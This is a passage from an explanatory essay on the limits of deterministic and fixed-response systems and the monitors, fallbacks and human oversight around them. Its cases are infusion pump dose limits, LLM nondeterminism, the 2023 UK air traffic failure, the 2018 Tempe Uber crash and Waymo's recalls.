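# Deterministic limits on AI systems, and human oversight of the cases they do not cover

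## What determinism does and does not guarantee

Many safety-critical machines, meaning those whose failure can kill, injure or do grave damage, can respond only in ways that their makers settled beforehand. Examples include autopilots, train brakes, drug pumps and reactor shutdown systems. Most machine-learning systems are limited in the same way once their developers have stopped training them and deployed them. Such a machine can go wrong in a situation that nobody planned for, so engineers and regulators rely on four main protections: a way of recognising the unfamiliar case, fixed bounds on what the machine may do, a safe way of stopping, and a person who takes over or decides.

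An everyday example is the infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse or doctor enters. Newer "smart" pumps check entries against a drug library, a stored table of acceptable doses for each drug. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, 2021) describes two kinds of limit. A soft limit produces a warning that the user can override. A hard limit blocks the infusion until the user enters an acceptable value. Too much insulin can kill, so a low limit on insulin seems like a good rule.

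In 2022 an intensive-care patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville who had overdosed on heart drugs eventually received more than 350 units of insulin an hour. The hospital's staff memo, *Calcium Channel / Beta Blocker Overdose Cheat Sheet* (2022), explains the treatment. An overdose of calcium channel blockers slows the heart, widens the blood vessels and reduces the pancreas's release of insulin. The heart then has to burn fatty acids, which it uses less well than carbohydrate. Very large doses of insulin help it burn carbohydrate again, and staff infuse concentrated sugar to keep the patient's blood sugar from falling too low.

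VUMC does not report how the pump responded. But a hard limit set for ordinary treatment would block 350 units an hour every time, whether a toxicologist ordered the dose or someone misplaced a decimal point, because the pump can check only the number. After a case review, people at the hospital added a separate entry for these overdoses to the pump's library, with insulin at up to 16 units per millilitre. At the standard strength of 1 unit per millilitre, the patient's dose required more than 350 millilitres of fluid an hour, which the hospital judged unsustainable. The new strength reduces that to about 22 millilitres an hour.

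### What "deterministic" means

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. The computer scientist Edward Lee (2016) writes in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* that a deterministic model defines exactly one behaviour for a given starting state and inputs. The output *y* and the next state *s′* depend only on the current state *s* and the input *x*, so *y* = *f*(*s*, *x*) and *s′* = *g*(*s*, *x*). A pump that keeps an hourly total may accept a dose at noon and block an identical one at ten past, and it is still deterministic, because the total is part of its state and has changed.

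Whether a system is deterministic then depends on what counts as input and output. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of the physical system itself, and that the same device can be deterministic under one description and not under another. The pump's software, for example, is deterministic if the output is the commanded rate, but it may not be if the output includes exactly when the motor turns, because ordinary programming languages leave timing out of their definition of correct behaviour.

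A fixed-response system differs slightly from a deterministic one. Its makers set its possible responses, or its rule for choosing among them, before use, and these do not change during use. Most deterministic machines in safety-critical work are also fixed-response systems, but a system can be one without being the other. For example, a program that picks between two stored replies by tossing a fair coin has fixed responses but is not deterministic. A program that learns from each day's data by a strict formula is deterministic, because what it has learned is part of its state, but its responses change from week to week.

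People often run determinism together with four other properties.

The first confusion is between determinism and being rule-based. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, such as "if the pressure exceeds this value, open the valve". Such a system can behave badly even when each rule is sensible. The "expert systems" of the 1980s drew conclusions from large collections of such rules. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that rules that were reasonable individually could together be inconsistent or leave gaps, which made the output faulty.

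A deterministic process can still be unpredictable. When the formula *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ) is applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, each value completely determines the next. But a small difference between two starting values doubles, on average, at every step, so a gap of one ten-millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 23 steps. Anyone who measures the starting value imperfectly soon loses the ability to forecast. Mathematicians call this chaos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses it to distinguish determinism from predictability. Prediction is also sometimes possible without determinism. The average of a million throws of a die is easy to forecast, even though nobody can foresee a single throw.

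Verification and correctness are different, although everyday speech treats them as one thing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its safety purpose. A system is correct in the sense that matters to a patient or passenger only if it passes both checks.

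### Four systems compared

The pump's drug library is a lookup table, which is close to the simplest kind of deterministic system. A pharmacist can check every row and predict what the pump will do. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested such a table for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose and then programmed pumps with deliberate errors. The pumps gave a warning for all 32 tenfold errors, and for 70 of the 96 twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors combined. When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps gave a warning in only 24 of 98 cases.

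The misses follow from the table. The limit for fentanyl, a strong painkiller, was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the lowest usual dose was 0.5. A nurse could therefore enter up to 4.4 times the lowest usual dose on any pump, at any time, without getting a warning. A tighter limit would catch more slips but also interrupt more proper treatment. The unit used only soft limits because intensive care sometimes requires more than the usual maximum, a problem similar to the one in Nashville.

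An image classifier is also deterministic, but this gives less assurance. It is a neural network that multiplies a picture's pixel values by many stored numbers, called weights, and gives the label with the highest score. Once the developers freeze the weights, the same picture produces the same label, at least on the same hardware and software. But nobody can read the label off the weights as a pharmacist reads a dose off a table. Researchers have switched the label, often to something absurd, by making changes too small for a person to see, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that small stickers on a real traffic sign can do the same. Training against such attacks helps only in part. The National Academies found that classifiers had not got much past 70 percent accuracy under attack on one well-established test. The same report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily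 on snow in the background, so its answers would have been perfectly repeatable but based on the wrong evidence.

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so with frozen weights the same prompt should produce exactly the same output.

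Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

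The cause lies in how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He's team found that the order can change with the number of requests a server is handling, because the server processes many users' requests together and its routines split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Many people had blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which may finish in any order, but the team ran the same multiplication on the same data a thousand times and got identical results. Where two tokens nearly tie, rounding determines which one is chosen, and every later token builds on the altered text.

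Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all thousand answers identical. They were also slower, lengthening a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a smaller overhead, about 34 percent, for a later version, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes to enforce repeatability only on the requests that need it. Fixing the "seed" of the random number generator is no substitute for these routines. It removes the chance in drawing tokens but does not change the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's commercial service, outputs still diverged, though rarely and at a small number of token positions. Even the routines that fix the order of addition guarantee repetition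 only while the model, the software and the device all stay the same, according to *DiFR* (2025).

Lee's point about inputs applies here in practice. If the input is the whole batch, the server is deterministic, as He's team say. For a single user, whose input is one request, it is not, because other users' requests affect the result. A developer who tests a model on a quiet server therefore can't be sure it will behave exactly the same way on a busy one.

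The fourth system is a program verified against a wrong specification. An insulin pump's software, for example, might come with a mathematical proof that no input can make it deliver more than some ordinary hourly ceiling. Such a pump is certain to fail the patient in Nashville, who needs more insulin than the ceiling allows.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high, so a faulty signal from a single sensor could trigger it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes the fault to the requirements, which had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of one bad sensor. It also claims that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all have come from failures of validation, where the requirements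 did not cover the hazards. The paper bases this claim on long experience and gives no tally of cases, so it is better treated as expert judgement than as a statistic. Even so, it places the weakness in the requirements, and determinism does not ensure that those are adequate.

### Why engineers want repeatability anyway

Repeatability is still useful. An engineer who finds a fault in a deterministic system can reproduce it with the same inputs, then change one thing and see whether it goes away. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) warns that without repeatability, faults become rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce or diagnose. *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* (Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues, 2021) likewise finds that nondeterministic programs are harder to test rigorously. Engineers can also run two copies of a deterministic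 controller on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a hardware fault. And a regulator who certifies a design based on its tests needs some reason to expect the units in service to behave as the test unit did.

A deterministic system either always fails on a given input or never does, so its failure rate in service is the probability that it receives an input on which it fails. Repeating a successful test a thousand times tests only that one input and provides no new information about the others. The failure rate can also rise without any change to the system, if it is used in a hospital with different patients or a city with different weather.

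Showing by testing alone that *F* is rare enough can take impractically long. Bloomfield and Rushby work through the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another *n* hours without one are only about even. (One derivation assumes that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset, which makes the chance of *n* more successes after *n* successes (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), just over a half.) Testers would therefore need about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and even with a thousand copies running at once they would need more than a century. Studying the design can reduce the testing needed. If engineers can justify 95 percent confidence that the design contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure support an expectation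 of about 10*n* more. Determinism helps engineers justify that confidence but is not enough by itself, and the whole calculation assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Repeatability can make a wrong rule more dangerous, because every copy of the device shares it. A sound rule can also fail if it relies on a wrong number. In November 2018, three critical-care patients in an English hospital trust received too much fentanyl from smart pumps. These pumps calculate the volume to deliver by dividing the dose by the drug's concentration, and in each case someone had entered the wrong concentration. In one case, a doctor ordered 25 micrograms and the pump delivered about 600. HSSIB found that the pumps' limits did not help because they also depended on the concentration being correct, and 25 micrograms was an acceptable dose. The manufacturer found no technical failure. Staff noticed quickly,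 and none of the three patients came to serious harm.

### Two meanings of "deterministic limit"

The phrase "deterministic limit" has two meanings, and arguments about safety go wrong when they switch between them. It can mean the limit of what a fixed system can handle. Nobody chooses that limit, and often nobody knows where it is until an accident reveals it. The phrase can also mean a bound that people deliberately set on what a system may do, such as a maximum dose or speed. This is more plainly called a hard limit, and it is fixed, checkable, and enforced whatever the system proposes.

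A hard limit is itself a fixed response, so it cannot handle every case. A ceiling on insulin doses protects a patient whose nurse mistypes the dose, but it endangers a patient who needs more insulin than the ceiling allows to treat an overdose of another drug. Imposing a hard limit means judging that the errors it prevents are more common or worse than the cases in which it blocks the right action. That judgement may be right even if the limit does harm in a particular ward.

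### The argument for combining protections

The case for putting limits, fallback and people around fixed systems runs in five steps.

1. A fixed-response system will meet inputs for which its response is wrong.
2. A monitor or a person can recognise enough of these inputs in time.
3. Something can then hold the system within bounds or bring it to a safe state.
4. A person can take over in time, or can decide the case better than the system would.
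5. Critical uses therefore need limits, fallback and human oversight together.

The inputs in step 1 are mostly edge cases, which are rare situations, or rare combinations of ordinary conditions, that the design did not provide for or provided for wrongly. Designers try to keep them out by stating an operational design domain, the conditions for which they built the system, such as place, weather, speed and type of patient. A related idea for systems that learned from data is the out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the training data. Step 1 can hold even when nothing has broken. The National Academies point out that road vehicles have a safety standard devoted to risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

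Step 2 requires a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether it is still safe to let the system act. A hard limit can do part of its job without a monitor, because it restricts the proposed action whether or not the case has been recognized as unusual. Step 3 depends on the fallback, which is what a machine or person does when the system cannot or should not continue. A good fallback ends in a safe state, a condition that the system can reach and hold with acceptably low risk. For road vehicles, this is usually called a minimal risk condition ("mitigated risk condition" in the 2026 UN rules), and it generally means that the vehicle has stopped, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

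Step 4 includes two different human jobs. In a takeover, a person resumes control of an automated system while it is running, perhaps with seconds to spare. In a referral, the system passes a single case to a person and carries on with the others, so the person may have minutes or days. Evidence that people do one of these jobs well is not evidence about the other. People in both jobs are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence available to them points against it.

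Step 1 is close to certain for any system that works in the open world. The middle steps are questions of degree, and their weaknesses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that once every 10,000 hours a system meets an input it would get wrong, that its monitor catches 90 percent of these inputs, and that the fallback then succeeds 90 percent of the time. Together, the monitor and fallback handle 81 percent of the dangerous cases. The system then fails about once every 53,000 hours, which is about five times better than without them but still far short of once every billion hours.

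A further protection that stopped half of the remaining cases would double the figure, if its failures were independent of the other protections' failures. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can establish that independence. Some situations are hard to interpret, and every layer may fail on them at once. The word "together" in step 5 relies on the hope that a limit, a fallback and a person mostly fail on different cases.

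## Why some inputs always fall outside the plan

Step 1 of the argument is that a fixed-response system will meet inputs it gets wrong. This happens even inside the system's operational design domain, the conditions that its designers chose. The claim would be trivial if it covered only failures outside that domain, such as a city taxi failing in the desert.

### Writing down the conditions

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines its levels of driving automation. A driving feature's ODD covers place, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. A Level 4 car drives itself without relying on a human to step in, but only inside its ODD, while a Level 5 car has no such restriction.

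ISO 34503, published in 2023, defines a shared vocabulary for writing ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (rain, fog, daylight) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). It divides these categories into narrower ones and defines them with numbers where possible, so "light rain" becomes a range of millimetres per hour.

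An operational design domain (ODD) that permits only the conditions it lists is safer than one that permits everything it does not exclude, because it leaves out conditions nobody thought of. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because unforeseen hazards can also arise within the listed conditions. For example, an ODD that permits driving on dry freeways at up to 65 mph still permits it when there is a sofa in the middle lane.

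Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs official approval for its operational design domain (ODD) in California. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025. The expansion added parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

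Narrowing an ODD can make a system safer within hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the company that day stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Engineers then began work on a final remedy for the behaviour itself.

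Waymo could do this because forecasts and maps give some warning of floods. An ODD can exclude only conditions that someone can name in advance and check for before the system encounters them. It can't exclude a police officer waving cars through a red light, because no forecast shows where that will happen.

### What counts as an edge case

In an edge case, the system responds wrongly even though no part has broken, so an identical spare gives the same wrong response. A spare does help with a component fault, in which a part stops working as its makers intended. For example, a spare camera can take over from one with a cracked lens.

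An edge case also differs from an ordinary error, which is a wrong response to a kind of input that the designers planned for and the system usually handles. Suppose a classifier misses one plain stop sign in 10,000. Stop signs are common, so engineers can collect thousands of examples, measure the error rate and work to reduce it. They may have no examples of an edge case until one occurs.

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, whether or not the system handles it correctly. A photograph from a new model of camera may be unlike anything in that data, and a classifier may still label it correctly. An edge case can also consist entirely of familiar things. Waymo's cars, for example, had already encountered many school buses when they began driving past stopped ones.

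These categories overlap. A coding mistake that appears only under one rare combination of conditions is a software fault to the programmer and an edge case to the people who run the system.

### Why no list is long enough

Writing a response to every unusual situation in advance is impractical because the combinations multiply too quickly. If 20 yes-or-no conditions describe a road scene (is it dark, are there cones, is a lane closed), there are about a million combinations. With 40 conditions there are about a trillion. If each car in a fleet of 4,500 met a combination new to the fleet every second, covering them all would take nearly eight years.

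Most combinations of conditions need no special response, so testers can try a sample and assume that the rest behave similarly. This assumption fails when a few conditions that are harmless separately cause trouble together. A tester can see each condition hundreds of times and never see the combination.

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that rare road events have a heavy tail. This means that each very rare kind of event adds almost no risk, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of it. He concludes that repeatedly driving a vehicle and fixing the failures that occur may never make it acceptably safe.

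Fixing each dangerous surprise as it appears can leave almost all the risk in place if that risk is spread across many rare kinds. Suppose one fleet faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million hours, and a second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion hours. Both fleets meet a surprise about once every 100,000 hours, so their early records look the same. If engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as it appears, the first fleet has no kinds left after ten surprises. The second has removed only 0.01% of its risk, so the average wait for its next surprise is almost unchanged.

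A log of past cases gives some idea of which fleet an operator has. If the log contains *N* cases, and *N*₁ kinds of case appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. For example, if a log of 10,000 unusual road situations includes 400 kinds seen only once, the chance that the next unusual situation is of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4 percent.

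If the log is shuffled, the last case is new when it arrives only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. This is true of *N*₁ of the *N* cases, so the chance that the last case is new is *N*₁/*N*. The next real case is in almost the same position, so its chance of being new is about the same.

The estimate measures novelty rather than failure, since a system may handle many new kinds of case well. It also depends on how finely the person keeping the log divides cases into kinds, as "lane closed" might be counted as one kind or split into fifty. Finally, it assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when the system moves to another city.

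### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, the UK's flight-planning system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied with international rules. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, traces what happened next.

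A flight plan describes a route partly as a series of waypoints, which are named points on the map. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, converts each plan to a European format and adds waypoints along the route. The UK software then has to find where the flight enters and leaves UK airspace, so that controllers get the details of that part. It accepts an exit point only if its code also appears in the plan the airline originally filed.

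1. It identified APSOV as the point of entry.
2. It tried SITET as the exit. Eurocontrol had added SITET, and the filed plan did not contain it, so the software rejected it.
3. It tried ETRAT and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The filed plan did contain the code DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it came near Britain.
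5. It now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that corrupt data would not reach controllers.

The backup took over at once, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped in the same way. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, because its main purpose was to cover hardware failures. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had already stopped the main system.

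The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. They contacted the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

The system handled about 800 plans in a typical busy hour, while staff typing them in by hand could manage about 60. Controllers therefore had to limit traffic, first to 360 flights an hour and by 13:00 to 30. They lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure caused no safety incidents, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some for days. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

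The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. NATS, the company that runs it, found that the failure required six attributes at once, including duplicate waypoints on either side of UK airspace and a filed plan that omitted the true exit point. To illustrate with invented figures, if each attribute occurred independently in one plan in 16, all six would coincide in about one plan in 17 million, even though each would appear about 500 times a day.

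A clean record over 15 million plans is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If one plan in five million could stop the system, it would still have a 5 percent chance of processing 15 million without a stoppage. The system averaged about 8,300 plans a day, so its record was compatible with a stoppage every 20 months on average. A Good–Turing estimate based on past failures would not have indicated this risk, because there were no past failures to count.

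People had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoint codes, although NATS is right that this combination was extremely difficult to predict and that nobody could test every combination. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and NATS's own design guide contained logic to deal with duplicates. The Civil Aviation Authority panel reports that the manufacturer missed this logic when it wrote the code, so the software did not cover an input that the design did. Testing that one rule would not have required testing every combination, and the panel said that it would have expected both companies to check it.

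### The Tempe crash of 2018

A system can also fail by putting something unfamiliar into a familiar category. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so the crash is evidence about that design, not about current cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its accident report HAR-19/03 (2019).

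| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The label becomes "other", and the software predicts that the object will stay still |
| 4.2 | The label becomes "vehicle", still with no predicted movement |
| 3.9 | The software predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the neighbouring lane |
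| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle", with no predicted movement |
| 2.5 | The software predicts that the "bicycle" will continue along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | The label becomes "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label becomes "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and there is no longer room to steer around it |
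| 0.2 | A warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away. A car braking hard from its speed of about 44 mph needs around 30 metres to stop. But the software was not designed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow lanes and that "other" objects would stay where they were, so whichever label it gave her, it did not predict that she would cross the road. Each time it changed the label, it also discarded her previous positions, which would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's path.

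The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only sound a warning and slow gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

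The design therefore relied on the operator in the situations that the software couldn't interpret. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

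### Waymo's recalls and the California freeway ban

Waymo's recent failures have a different pattern. Its cars followed ordinary driving rules in places where people had temporarily suspended them. A stopped school bus suspends the usual right to drive past, cones suspend the use of a lane, and a police officer's hand can override a green light. The company's recalls from late 2025 onwards include examples of all of these. (A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so it usually just updates their software.)

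The school-bus failures began with an August 2025 software update that changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this account and records 12 traffic tickets and no collisions. A letter quoted by Government Technology describes a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

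Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025 so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, while Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may therefore have fixed the problem after the first update failed to.

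Problems in freeway work zones have been harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

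Waymo paused freeway driving again and changed its software so that the cars would recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, which Wilkins (2026) also describes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

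Another November incident involved a police "traffic break" rather than cones or signs. California police sometimes run these to clear debris or an accident. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake one. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to hold it back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice when he moved to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway.

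The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had entered a work zone despite earlier restrictions and corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return. The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

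On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet; for now the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed an update for that problem on 6 November.

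The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter cites Waymo's report that it has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A system with a good average record can still fail in a particular kind of situation, such as when people suspend a rule. These situations are hard to list in advance because people improvise. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if a diversion leads onto a freeway that it may not use. A power cut can suspend the rules at every junction in a district at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

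### Whether fixing failures uses them up

The usual reply is that engineers fix each failure after it happens. Hogan concludes, "Recall by recall, we'll turn these Waymos into upstanding citizens." Software has an advantage here because an update can reach the whole fleet, while a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. NATS corrected its code within 21 days, and that combination of six attributes should not stop the system again.

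If the mix of situations stays the same and every fix works, new kinds of situation must become rarer. How quickly they do depends on how much of the total probability lies in rare kinds. Suppose the *k*th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/*k*ᵃ, where *a* is greater than 1. After *n* cases, engineers have probably seen most kinds with a probability above 1/*n* and missed most of those below it. The total probability of the missed kinds falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᵇ, where *b* = 1 − 1/*a*.

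With *a* = 2, halving the chance of a new kind takes four times as many cases. With *a* = 1.25 it takes 32 times as many, and with *a* = 1.1 about 2,000 times as many. In the earlier example, an operator with 10,000 logged cases had a 4 percent chance that the next would be of a new kind. After 40,000 cases, that chance would be 2 percent if *a* were 2, but 3 percent if *a* were 1.25. An operator can track how quickly the chance is falling by recalculating *N*₁/*N* as the log grows. Koopman's argument is strongest when *a* is close to 1, and that needs to be measured for each system.

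Waymo's record casts doubt on the assumption that every fix works. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November 2026, despite restrictions or updates in between, so knowing about the problem was not enough to prevent the next incident. If all closed freeway lanes count as one kind of situation, the company has met it many times without solving it. If a ramp sign in Phoenix and a row of cones near San Francisco count as different kinds, each fix may have worked for its own case but not for a slightly different one.

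The situations a system encounters also change over time. When Waymo opened freeway service, its cars encountered work zones at freeway speed. It now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no programmed response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Designers can also introduce failures in existing situations when they update the software. School buses and the rule about priority vehicles both existed before August 2025, but the failure appeared only when an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

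Public figures are not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars are failing in new ways less often. There were 13 work-zone entries in April and May and 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, but the recall filings do not give the freeway miles driven in either period, so the rates can't be compared. The fleet did grow. A recall in May 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles, compared with 4,488 in November 2026. If each car met new kinds of situation half as often as before, the larger fleet would still meet almost twice as many.

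## Recognising an input the system was not built for

Step 2 of the argument is that a monitor or a person can recognise, in time, enough of the inputs that the system would get wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a system to withhold an answer. One is ambiguity, where the input resembles past cases with different outcomes, such as a shadow on a scan that could be a tumour or a cyst. The other is novelty, where the input is very different from everything in the training data. A model can be confident about a novel input, so a check that works for ambiguity may miss novelty.

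### Checks on named conditions

The simplest runtime monitor compares measurable conditions with the operational design domain. A driving system can check whether the car is inside the approved map, whether the rain is too heavy and whether every camera is working. Each check is a plain rule that engineers can test.

A monitor has to infer some conditions from indirect evidence. The one described in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compares the lane markings and landmarks that a car detects with those on a detailed map. A poor match suggests that the car has left its domain or that its perception is failing. The monitor combines this evidence with earlier test results on the conditions in which perception fails.

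Other checks depend only on the physical situation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that can limit a small rover's speed, position and distance from obstacles. The monitor needs to detect that something is close, but it can do this without identifying it.

A lane that workers closed an hour ago can still pass every test of map, weather and sensor health, as Waymo's missed closures illustrate.

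### Scores computed from the model

Statistical checks reduce each input to a single score and raise an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, without needing a list of conditions. Three common scores use the internal numbers of a classifier, which gives each possible label *c* a raw score *z*_c.

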